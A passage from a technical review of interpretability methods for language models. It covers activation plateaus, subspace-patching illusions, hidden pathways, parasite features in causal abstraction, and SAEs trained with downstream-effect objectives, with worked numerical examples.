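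At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, p had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore think that p for the true features of language models is probably at least 2.3, since contrastive directions are unlikely to match those features perfectly. This is plausible, but p would also be 2.3 if the directions were exact and the error correction were weak.

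The toy model shows that the test can detect feature-specific error correction. The model is less useful for predicting the exponent in a language model, partly because its neurons suppress small inputs by design. Each computes tanh(x)³, which turns 1 into 0.44 but 0.1 into 0.001. The features are also orthogonal at the layer where the experimenters push, and superposition occurs only in the hidden layer. In a language model, the features would already overlap in the residual stream.

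### Other explanations

A network without superposition would also produce an exponent above 2 if it had fewer features than dimensions and each feature had its own direction and threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that they cannot show computation in superposition directly. They argue that such computation would require feature-specific error correction, and that they have found signs of this correction.

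They also suggest that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness that the network learned, with broad regions of activation space leading to the same result. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found such regions by moving activations around circles of constant norm and measuring how fast the output of a few layers changed. The output changed slowly near real activations, and a barrier of fast change usually separated two real activations. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one slow region, or basin.

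Some basins correspond to recognisable features. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at the first token of a reply into a refusal basin made the model refuse to say why the sky is blue. Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to set the strength of steering from English to Chinese. On web text not used for tuning, this gave 6.6% non-Chinese tokens, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength.

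Basins could explain the exponent without a separate threshold for every feature. If the edge of a basin is closer in directions towards another kind of real text than in directions that lie between two of these, single contrastive directions will break the plateau sooner than mixtures. The control made from random differences doesn't rule this out, because each control direction averages the differences between 30 unrelated pairs and so points towards no particular kind of text. A stricter control would use directions towards single real activations. The difference between two unrelated texts should mix many features, so the exponent should be near 2 if error correction is feature-specific, but could be higher if the basin explanation is right.

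Another possibility is that ordinary activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers pull small deviations back to it. Because the surface is curved, a feature's direction could then vary across it. Pushing an activation towards feminine sentences might keep it close to the surface, while a mixture of two such pushes might move it off the surface.

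Under any of these explanations, the network responds differently to contrastive directions than to the controls. It remains uncertain whether this is because the contrastive directions are features that the network computes with in superposition.

### Privilege and large effects

The results only weakly support the idea that directions with the largest effects are features. A mixture of two features has a slightly smaller effect than either of them, but the effects of different features can vary much more. In the experiment, the largest effects, measured by KL divergence, were up to about 70 times the smallest. Suppose two features break the plateau at 10 degrees and a third at 40. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of the first two breaks it at about 10.5 degrees, so a ranking by effect would put this mixture far above the third feature.

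A search that gradually adjusts a direction to increase its effect would also have trouble finding the less sensitive features. In the two-direction model, suppose that d₂ is twice as sensitive as d₁. The search climbs towards d₁ only if it starts at an angle φ from d₁ that satisfies

tan φ < (1/2)^(p/(p − 2)).

At p = 3 this angle is about 7 degrees, but at p = 2.3 it is only 0.3 degrees. A search that starts almost anywhere else between the two features ends at d₂, so it still finds a single feature rather than a mixture, but it misses the other one.

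This may be why MELBO directions had exponents somewhat above 2, but the search could also account for part of that result. If two directions are separate peaks of roughly equal height, the effect must dip somewhere between them, which tends to raise p. A purely quadratic response would not normally have two such peaks, so finding them is evidence of a nonlinearity, though not necessarily of features.

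The test gave a negative result for J-lens directions, which are also defined by their downstream effects. Each one comes from the average effect of small changes on one token's score. Ferreira da Silva tested them on 100 pairs of Chinese tokens in Qwen3.6-27B, and the network did not favour them over their mixtures, although it did favour contrastive directions over theirs. Because the J-lens otherwise seems to work well, Ferreira da Silva took this as a reason to trust both the J-lens and the exponent test somewhat less. One possible explanation is that a J-lens direction combines everything at its layer that raises a token's score, which could include several features.

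Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with a high exponent instead of a large effect. They tentatively conclude that this search finds directions that have high exponents but do not otherwise behave like features. An exponent above 2 therefore seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

*In search of natural features* (2026), a set of preliminary experiments by a co-author of Hänni and colleagues, found a similar result using a different score. This score measures how much more an MLP in GPT-2 small amplifies a direction when the activation along it is already large than when it is small. SAE latents scored higher than ordinary activations, which supports the view that they matter to the network. But when the experimenter maximised the score from more than 100,000 starting points, every search ended at one of the same four directions. These corresponded roughly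 to the word "the", white space, the continuation of a word, and abstract nouns. The SAE latents were not close to being local maxima. Measures of error correction therefore seem better suited to checking directions proposed by another method than to finding features.

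## Can a direction control behaviour through a route the network does not use?

Replacing a candidate direction's value with the value it has on another real input rules out directions whose value never varies. But a direction can still pass this test if it combines two unrelated parts, one that varies with the input but has no effect on behaviour and another that can affect behaviour but never varies.

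### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe this problem for subspace patching. In its simplest form, this technique runs the network on input B but gives the activation the projection onto a unit direction v that it has on input A:

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that later layers use only the second. Inputs with some concept produce the activation (1, 0), and inputs without it produce (−1, 0). The first coordinate separates the inputs but is causally disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0 on real inputs. Patching along either coordinate alone does not change the output.

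If A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0) and v = (0.707, 0.707), the projections of A and B onto v are 0.707 and −0.707. The patch therefore adds 1.414v, or (1, 1), to B. The result is (0, 1), an activation that no input produces. This layer normally sends no information about the concept to the output, but the patch changes the output by raising the second coordinate from 0 to 1, which makes v seem to carry the concept.

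If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the patch changes the second coordinate by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ. The change is largest at 45 degrees, so a search for the direction with the strongest patching effect would find the equal mixture. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a search of this kind that uses gradient descent to learn one or more directions whose patches produce a chosen change in the output.

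Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that occurs only once. The model partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for this variable in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to matter little for the task, and in the residual stream just after it. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, which a matrix converts into 768 outputs. The matrix's null space, the set of directions it sends to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions.

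The table gives the average percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. Above 100%, the average preference reverses.

| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the null-space part | 0% | 13.9% |

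In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence anything by itself. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so there the experimenters instead removed the part in the null space of three attention heads that copy the name. This made little difference. They also found a direction with a stronger effect in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist whatever the MLP has learned.

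Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they patched GPT-2 XL to change facts, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that these patches closely resemble a common type of fact edit, which makes a small change to an MLP's output weights. The resemblance may explain why such edits can succeed in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

### Is it a fault to use the null space?

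Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a faithful direction can also have a large null-space part. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate is the obvious carrier of the input. Patching its value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the equal mixture of the first two coordinates instead gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5.

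Wu and colleagues split the third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The direction would therefore fail the test, even though everyone agrees it is faithful.

However, this result depends on the remainder's length, which is only 0.447. Subspace patching uses unit vectors, and when the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives an output of 5 and keeps the whole effect. The prediction in a footnote to the reply, that rescaling would make the loss larger, is wrong. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test after rescaling, because the remainder lies along the same line. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. Because the toy network's output depends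 on only one direction, the test cannot tell the two cases apart, and the network cannot be used to settle the dispute.

The reply's general point is still correct, because activations usually vary partly within the null space of the next weights, so a direction that follows this variation closely will have a null-space part too. The stronger evidence about GPT-2 is that replacing the MLP's whole activation did not shift the answer in the intended direction, whereas in the toy network, replacing the whole hidden activation changes the output completely.

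Algebra alone cannot rule out that the MLP contains two representations of the variable whose effects cancel, because this describes the same network equally well. In the two-dimensional example, activations along (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) both vary with the concept and push the output in opposite directions. Patching only one of them stops the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think that strong features whose effects almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common, and their result with random weights supports this view.

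Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and the measure in the table can reach 50% when the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this measure in the original paper, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. For the experiment on facts, Wu and colleagues object that DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so the direction may only mean "give this answer".

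When they repeated the search on the names task, patches changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Both sides therefore agree on how GPT-2 does the task, and differ mainly over whether to call the MLP patch's effect an "illusion". Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it.

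### Harmless and pernicious divergence

The activation (0, 1) in the example is divergent, meaning it lies outside the range of activations that real inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even combining real activations can cause divergence. If ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. They also measured divergence in language models after three common interventions: adding differences between averages, substituting SAE reconstructions and patching with DAS.

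Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that chooses class A when the sum of three neurons is positive. One neuron computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Inputs in class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs in class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Of the three later neurons, one is 0 for all four inputs, and the other two identify class A. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this direction to the class B activations (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the first neuron to 0.5 and leaves the other two at 0. The network now classifies the input as A,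 as the experimenter intended, but only because of a neuron it never uses to recognise A.

A hidden pathway may also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same neuron contributes to a third class, C. A signal from the context must normally be stronger than 1 to produce C, but after the intervention 0.8 is enough. An experimenter who tested only contexts with weaker signals would miss this change.

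Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the patch is meant to support. If the goal is only to make the network choose A, it may not matter which neuron is responsible, but the result misleads anyone who wants to know how the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by training the patch to keep activations close to averages of real activations with the desired variable values. This preserved the patch's accuracy in one language model, but they note that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller.

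Distance from ordinary activations is a poor warning sign that an intervention works through a route the network does not use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, they paired successful interventions that needed an added pathway with ones that did not. By two common measures of distance, the intervention that needed the pathway was farther from ordinary activations in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

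A check on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited later neurons to their ranges on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. When the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges, in 82% to 100% of comparisons the intervention that needed the pathway lost more of its effect. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

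When Liu and Chen planted a pathway of the detectable kind, 81% to 100% of the successful patches from DAS on the pronoun task got most of their effect from it. This does not show how common such pathways are in ordinary models, because the planted ones were strong. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for verb agreement, in a search that excluded the direction DAS had already found and the directions along which activations ordinarily vary most. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in most of these tests, but the check would miss many that keep each neuron within its usual range.

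### How flexible can an alignment map be?

DAS is a form of causal abstraction, a broader method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The experimenter chooses an alignment map, an invertible function that gives each activation new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The experimenter then swaps the values of those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. If the output always matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. In DAS, the map is a rotation, and each new coordinate is the activation's projection onto one direction.

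The definition does not require the alignment map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some restriction on the map, passing the test is uninformative, because under fairly weak assumptions an alignment map exists between any network and any algorithm. These assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations and that the layer's activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly, the activations then contain all the information about the input, so a flexible enough map can itself compute the algorithm's variable. It can then convert the swapped coordinates back into an activation that leads to the required output.

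They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the names task. The maps still matched a names algorithm on 100% of swaps. The maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as the models trained, so the simplicity of a successful map may provide information that its accuracy does not. But there is no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Some variables may be represented nonlinearly, and researchers would miss them if they ruled out nonlinear maps.

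### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues define a discriminative direction as one along which activations fall into two separate groups, such as sentences with masculine and feminine subjects. They define a steering direction as one along which moving the activations far enough reliably selects one of two outputs, such as a singular or plural verb. A parasite feature appears when an alignment map uses a discriminative direction to control movement along a steering direction, although the two are independent in the network.

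Unlike the parts of the earlier illusion, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. The network may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" and the steering direction to choose the number of the verb, but it does not use gender to choose the number. The patched activation may even be one that the network ordinarily produces for other inputs.

A linear map makes this easy because it can read from one direction and write to another. Let p be the discriminative direction and q the steering direction, and suppose that they are orthogonal. The map in the proof then changes an activation as follows:

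h_B′ = h_B + (p·h_A − p·h_B)(p + λq).

The first bracket measures the difference in gender, and λ sets how far this difference moves the activation towards a different verb. A rotation cannot amplify the movement in this way because it has to read and write along the same direction.

The theorem states that such a map exists under three conditions:

- The layer has a steering direction for the output.
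- The layer has a discriminative direction for the input.
- The groups are far enough apart, and each is compact enough, for swaps between groups to change the output and swaps within a group to leave it alone. The two directions also must not lie along the same line.

For example, suppose that feminine subjects have projections onto p above 1, masculine subjects have projections below −1, and projections vary by at most 0.1 within each group. Suppose also that the verb is plural when the projection onto q is above 1 and singular when it is below −1, and that ordinary activations lie 2 to 3 units from zero along q. Then any λ between 2 and 10 works. With λ = 3, replacing a masculine subject with a feminine one moves the activation at least 6 units along q, enough to go from −3 to 3. A swap between two feminine subjects moves it at most 0.3, too little to cross a threshold.

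The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers before any swap. Otherwise, leaving the output unchanged would not make it correct. A version of the theorem for rotations needs a wider separation between the groups, because a rotation turns only half of that separation into movement along q, as in the 45-degree patch.

To test whether, in practice, linear maps find routes that a network does not use, Sutter and colleagues invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, follows the normal rules of English, so there is no reason to expect it to use this one. They trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new pairs.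 The map rotates the activation and then applies a linear transformation to only two of the new coordinates.

Swapping one of the transformed coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb's number in the new sentences, with strong effects in many layers. The rotation alone was less consistent. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap changed the odds of a plural verb relative to a singular one by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, with a factor of about 12, so ordinary DAS may find parasites too.

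The theorem does not strictly cover this task because the network does not follow the invented rule. The experimenters instead trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to leave the verb unchanged. Still, the result shows that a direction can pass a swap test on new sentences while representing a rule that the network does not have.

### Did Llama's carry variable pass for the wrong reason?

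A parasite is more likely to mislead when the proposed variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, for example, a network might compute whether the units digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, carry a one to the tens. A swap that removes the carry should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations, but Sutter and colleagues found one with a more flexible map, which worked best at layer 20.

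Removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found left accuracy on two-digit addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% ± 0.13 after removing random two-dimensional subspaces. If all pairs of final digits are equally common, 45% of such additions involve a carry, so losing the carry variable should have caused far more errors. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally keep the carry in this subspace, but not proof, since other components can compensate for a removed one.

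Removing both dimensions was important because ablating a single mixed direction can make it look necessary, for the same reason that patching makes it look sufficient. In the two-dimensional example, removing the component along v = (0.707, 0.707) turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because the ablation moves the activation along the dormant coordinate. Removing both coordinates gives (0, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

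A further experiment makes the parasitic explanation more convincing. The experimenters trained the map to use the carry to change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and this worked at least 96.6% of the time for every amount. A real carry would not add 3 or 7 to an answer, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the map found the model's own carry variable. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

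The clearest way to tell a parasitic case from a faithful one is to plot the plane of the map's two transformed coordinates. For each point in the plane, Sutter and colleagues chose a random prompt, moved its activation there and recorded how the output changed. They then compared the resulting regions with the positions of ordinary activations.

For ordinary verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs, so the variation that separates the inputs also selects the output. For gender and verb number, subjects of the two genders formed separate groups, but both groups lay in a central region where the verb did not change. The regions that produce singular and plural verbs lay on either side of it, along a line perpendicular to the one separating the genders. The carry plot had the same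 layout, but its outer regions added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it.

The positions of the ordinary activations are better evidence than the right angle. A linear map can change angles by stretching the plane, but it can't move a point from one output region to another. A right angle also doesn't prove that the network treats two directions independently. Sutter and colleagues admit that independence is hard to define in a deep network, and they rely partly on knowing that gender and verb number are unrelated in English.

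### Directions found by maximising their effect

Searches such as MELBO and Power Steering face fewer constraints than DAS. DAS needs a direction along which activations vary between inputs, because that variation sets the size of each patch. MELBO and Power Steering add a vector of fixed length, so they need only a direction that changes the output when added, even if it is dormant on every real input. Their success is therefore evidence that adding the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that the network ordinarily uses that direction to produce it.

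*Power Steering* checked whether ordinary activations extend along the vector. This rules out a purely dormant direction, but not a partly dormant one. In the two-dimensional example, activations vary with the concept along (0.707, 0.707), and adding this vector changes the output, but one component accounts for the variation and the other for the change in output. An experimenter needs to show that the same component both varies with the concept and changes the output.

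An experimenter can start with the gradient g of the output at the source layer. For two similar inputs that differ in the concept, with activations h_A and h_B, patching along the direction v changes the output by about (v·h_A − v·h_B)(v·g), while patching the whole difference between the activations changes it by about g·(h_A − h_B). In the example these values are 1 and 0, so the patch along v creates an effect that the whole difference does not have. The experimenter should confirm these estimates by actually replacing the activations, since gradients can miss large changes. Even if the whole difference has no effect, the layer could contain two routes that cancel, and the experimenter would have to trace each one through later layers to check.

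## What features are found when downstream effect is part of the objective?

MELBO and Power Steering search for directions with large downstream effects on one or a few prompts, and their objectives don't require the directions to describe ordinary activations. Several other methods fit a set of directions to a layer's activations on a large dataset, as an SAE does, but use downstream effects to choose the best set. These methods measure downstream effect differently, so they find different features.

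### Rotating activations to suit the next layer

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. They look for new coordinates in which each feature interacts with only a few features in the next layer.

The method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each layer, it finds the principal components of the activations, discards those with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to have a variance of 1. It then computes the Jacobian to the next layer on every input, stacks these matrices into one tall matrix, and takes its right singular vectors as the new coordinates. Finally, it discards directions with singular values near zero and multiplies the others by their singular values.

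Power Steering compares directions by their effect per unit of length, but after the rescaling, one unit is one standard deviation of ordinary activations. This reverses the ranking in the earlier example, where activations barely varied along the direction that later layers amplified more. The singular values of the two directions change from 10 and 2 to 1 and 6.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions in the new basis with plain principal components, which ignore downstream effects, in five small transformers they trained to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layers, they counted about 14 principal components with no apparent relevance to the output, but only three such directions in the new basis. However, the individual new directions were not clearly easier to interpret. These networks add using waves of several frequencies, and in four of the five networks, principal components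 matched a single frequency at least as often as the new directions did.

The best result came from a small image classifier, where the method found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. The principal components spread this distinction over several directions. In the last layer, the single direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the model's own output. When Bushnaq and colleagues set each image's value along the direction to the average for its true category, the model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The direction therefore both represents the category and affects the answer, at values close to those that real images produce.

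The method was much less successful on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but so did principal components. Most of the other directions that Bushnaq and colleagues inspected had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain the text on which it was moderately active. They could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between layers before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1, but this was true of both bases. (The prediction loss is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.)

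Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which would violate the method's main assumption. This fits with the fact that singular vectors fail to separate overlapping features. The amount of data may also have mattered, since they computed the Jacobians for GPT-2 on only 500 sequences. In a much smaller model, where they could use 50,000 sequences, the new basis had consistently sparser connections than principal components did.

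### Matching the output instead of the activation

An ordinary SAE treats all reconstruction errors of the same length as equally bad, even if one changes the model's answer and another has no effect. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction term altogether. Their end-to-end SAE replaces the activation with the SAE's output and runs the rest of the model as usual. Training minimises

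KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁,

where y is the model's original distribution over the next token, ŷ is the distribution after the replacement, and φ sets the penalty on active latents. The model's own weights stay fixed.

In the middle of GPT-2 small, an SAE trained with downstream effect in its objective raised the prediction loss less than 45% as much as an ordinary SAE with the same number of active latents. Braun and colleagues found that a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAE.

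However, the activations in later layers differed from the originals much more than they did with an ordinary SAE, so the model was reaching similar predictions by a partly different computation. Braun and colleagues had anticipated that the SAE might rely on part of a later layer that the model normally uses for something else, or not at all. This risk resembles the problem of hidden pathways in patching. End-to-end SAEs that started from different random seeds also learned quite different dictionaries. Many sets of directions can therefore preserve the output, so preserving it does not show that the model uses any particular set.

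A second version also penalizes the squared difference between the original and altered activations at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
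| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The second version kept most of the gain in efficiency. It reproduced later activations about as accurately as an ordinary SAE, and its dictionaries were similar from one seed to another. The extra term that stabilised them applies to activations rather than the output, so this stability depended on a representational criterion as well as the causal one.

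Braun and colleagues consider the objection that training directly on a measure of quality makes the measure less informative. They reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance, so optimising for this is reasonable. That is a good reason to use the objective, but a high score is still weak evidence that the latents are features, because dictionaries with very different latents can achieve similar scores.

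The objective rewards preserving the output with few active latents, rather than large effects as such. This may be why Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end latents were no more disruptive than ordinary ones.

### Keeping small but influential latents

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction objective but changed which latents the SAE may use. They started from a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. Their gradient SAE instead keeps the k latents with the highest scores on

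z_i (1 + β|d_i·g|),

where z_i is the latent's activation, d_i is its direction, and g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the layer's activation. The product z_i|d_i·g| estimates how much removing the latent would change the loss.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, d_i·g typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimated effect counted about two and a half times as much as the activation. For example, a latent with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would score 12 and rank above a latent with an activation of 4 and a derivative of 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, which would score 6.

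With 32 active latents per token, this reduced the share of latents that were inactive over five consecutive batches from 43% to 34%. It also slightly reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The largest difference was in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the output tokens that its direction most directly promotes, then added the direction to activations in arbitrary contexts. On average, this raised the probability of those tokens more than five times as much as with an ordinary TopK SAE, and it raised the probability of other tokens less. Three human raters found the two kinds of latent about equally easy to interpret.

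The most effective latents in the two SAEs were about equally strong. The average differed because the gradient SAE had fewer latents that failed to affect their own tokens. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradient SAE learned more of the naturally influential directions, rather than directions with unnaturally large effects. In this case, including effects in training seems to have reduced the number of weak latents without producing the extreme ones that a search for the maximum effect might find.

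The choice of latents depends on the next token in the text, even though the model has not yet received that token as input, because the prediction loss depends on it. When the model gives the correct token a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, and the SAE again keeps the largest latents. Olmo and colleagues also acknowledge that the gradient may be uninformative on an activation plateau.

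### Few connections instead of strong ones

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue that features are more useful for understanding a network when each feature in an MLP's output depends on only a few features in its input. They compare an MLP to a function in a computer program, which is much easier to understand if it has five arguments than if it has 32,000.

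Their method trains two TopK SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y. To find how the two sets of latents are connected, it decodes the input latents, runs the result through the MLP, and encodes what comes out. The Jacobian entry J_ij is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|,

up to constant factors, where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions. Penalising the sum of absolute values, known as an L1 penalty, tends to push most entries towards zero and leave a few large ones.

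A sparse Jacobian has few connections, but they need not be strong. Enlarging an entry of the Jacobian tends to help a search such as MELBO, but it increases Farnik and colleagues' penalty. Suppose that an MLP sends (x, y) to (3x, 0.5y). With latents along these axes, the entries are 3, 0.5 and two zeros, which add up to 3.5. If we rotate both dictionaries by 45 degrees, the entries become 1.75, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.75, which add up to 6. The squares add up to 9.25 either way, so the total strength is the same. The original axes have a lower penalty because each affects only one output, so the weak axis is as acceptable as the strong one.

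However, the sparsest Jacobian does not always correspond to the features. In the earlier example, the features are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and each has its own output, which responds in proportion to the activation's component along that feature. Latents along v₁ and v₂ each affect their own output by 1 and the other's by 0.6, so the Jacobian's entries add up to 3.2. Latents along (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) each affect only one output, by 0.8, so their entries add up to only 1.6. But with this second pair, an activation that contains only v₁ needs two latents instead of one. If k is small, good reconstruction therefore requires the true features, but a larger k or λ could lead the SAE to learn the second pair.

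The full Jacobian would be enormous. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, it would have about a trillion entries. But a TopK SAE has only k active latents per token, so with k = 32, at most 1,024 entries per token can be nonzero. For the MLPs in GPT-2 and similar models, Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries directly:

J = (E_y W₂) φ′ (W₁ D_x).

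E_y contains the encoder directions of the active output latents, and D_x contains the dictionary directions of the active input latents. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's weights, and φ′ contains the slopes of its neurons' activation functions. On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

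In Pythia-410M, setting λ to around 0.5 made the Jacobian far sparser, while the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions only slightly less well. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Above λ = 1, quality fell in the smaller models that Farnik and colleagues tested, and almost all of the drop was in the output SAE.

Some of the strongest remaining connections were unsurprising. One linked an input latent and an output latent that were both active on words such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t". A strong connection may therefore pass on an existing feature instead of computing a new one.

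### Can the SAEs satisfy the penalty without becoming sparser?

The easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to make the output latents smaller. Halving them all would halve every entry of the Jacobian without removing any connections. Farnik and colleagues limit this by resetting every dictionary direction to unit length after each training step. Smaller latents then can't be offset by longer directions, so they make the output SAE's reconstruction too short and increase its error.

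Some shrinkage can still lower the total loss. In a simple model where the whole reconstruction shrinks together, a Jacobian penalty equal to a tenth of the output's squared length would make the best reconstruction 5% too short. This may partly explain why the penalty mainly harms the output SAE, which Farnik and colleagues leave as an open question. The input SAE can't reduce the penalty this way because it enters the penalty's formula only through its dictionary directions, whose length is fixed.

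Farnik and colleagues tested whether the Jacobian had become sparser or whether its entries had only shrunk. Suppose four entries are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Halving them all shrinks them without making them sparser, and it reduces the sum from 6 to 3 and the largest entry from 3 to 1.5. Reducing only the last three to 0.1 makes them sparser, and it reduces the sum to 3.3 but leaves the largest entry at 3. In their SAEs, measures that depend on all the entries fell much more than measures dominated by the largest ones, so most of the change was an increase in sparsity.

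The penalty might also hide a connection in a sudden jump. If an output latent stays constant as an input latent falls, then drops to zero, the derivative is zero on either side of the jump even though the total change is large. Farnik and colleagues checked this by lowering individual input latents by 1, from a median value of about 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. In a closer look at Pythia-70M, most of the exceptions were jumps of this kind. Such jumps seem too rare to account for much of the sparsity, but the test covered only output latents that were already active. The Jacobian is zero for inactive output latents, even if removing an input latent would activate one of them.

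### Does the sparsity belong to the model?

This training keeps the language model's weights fixed, and the Jacobian contains those weights. That is one reply to the objection that the training makes the autoencoders' computation sparse instead of the language model's. The SAEs choose the coordinates, but the connections can be sparse only if the MLP has some structure that suitable coordinates can reveal.

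Farnik and colleagues tested this by repeating the training on Pythia models with randomized weights. This control matters because ordinary SAEs can receive similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers. The Jacobians were substantially sparser in the trained models, with or without the penalty, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in trained models. This suggests that the method detects something the models learned.

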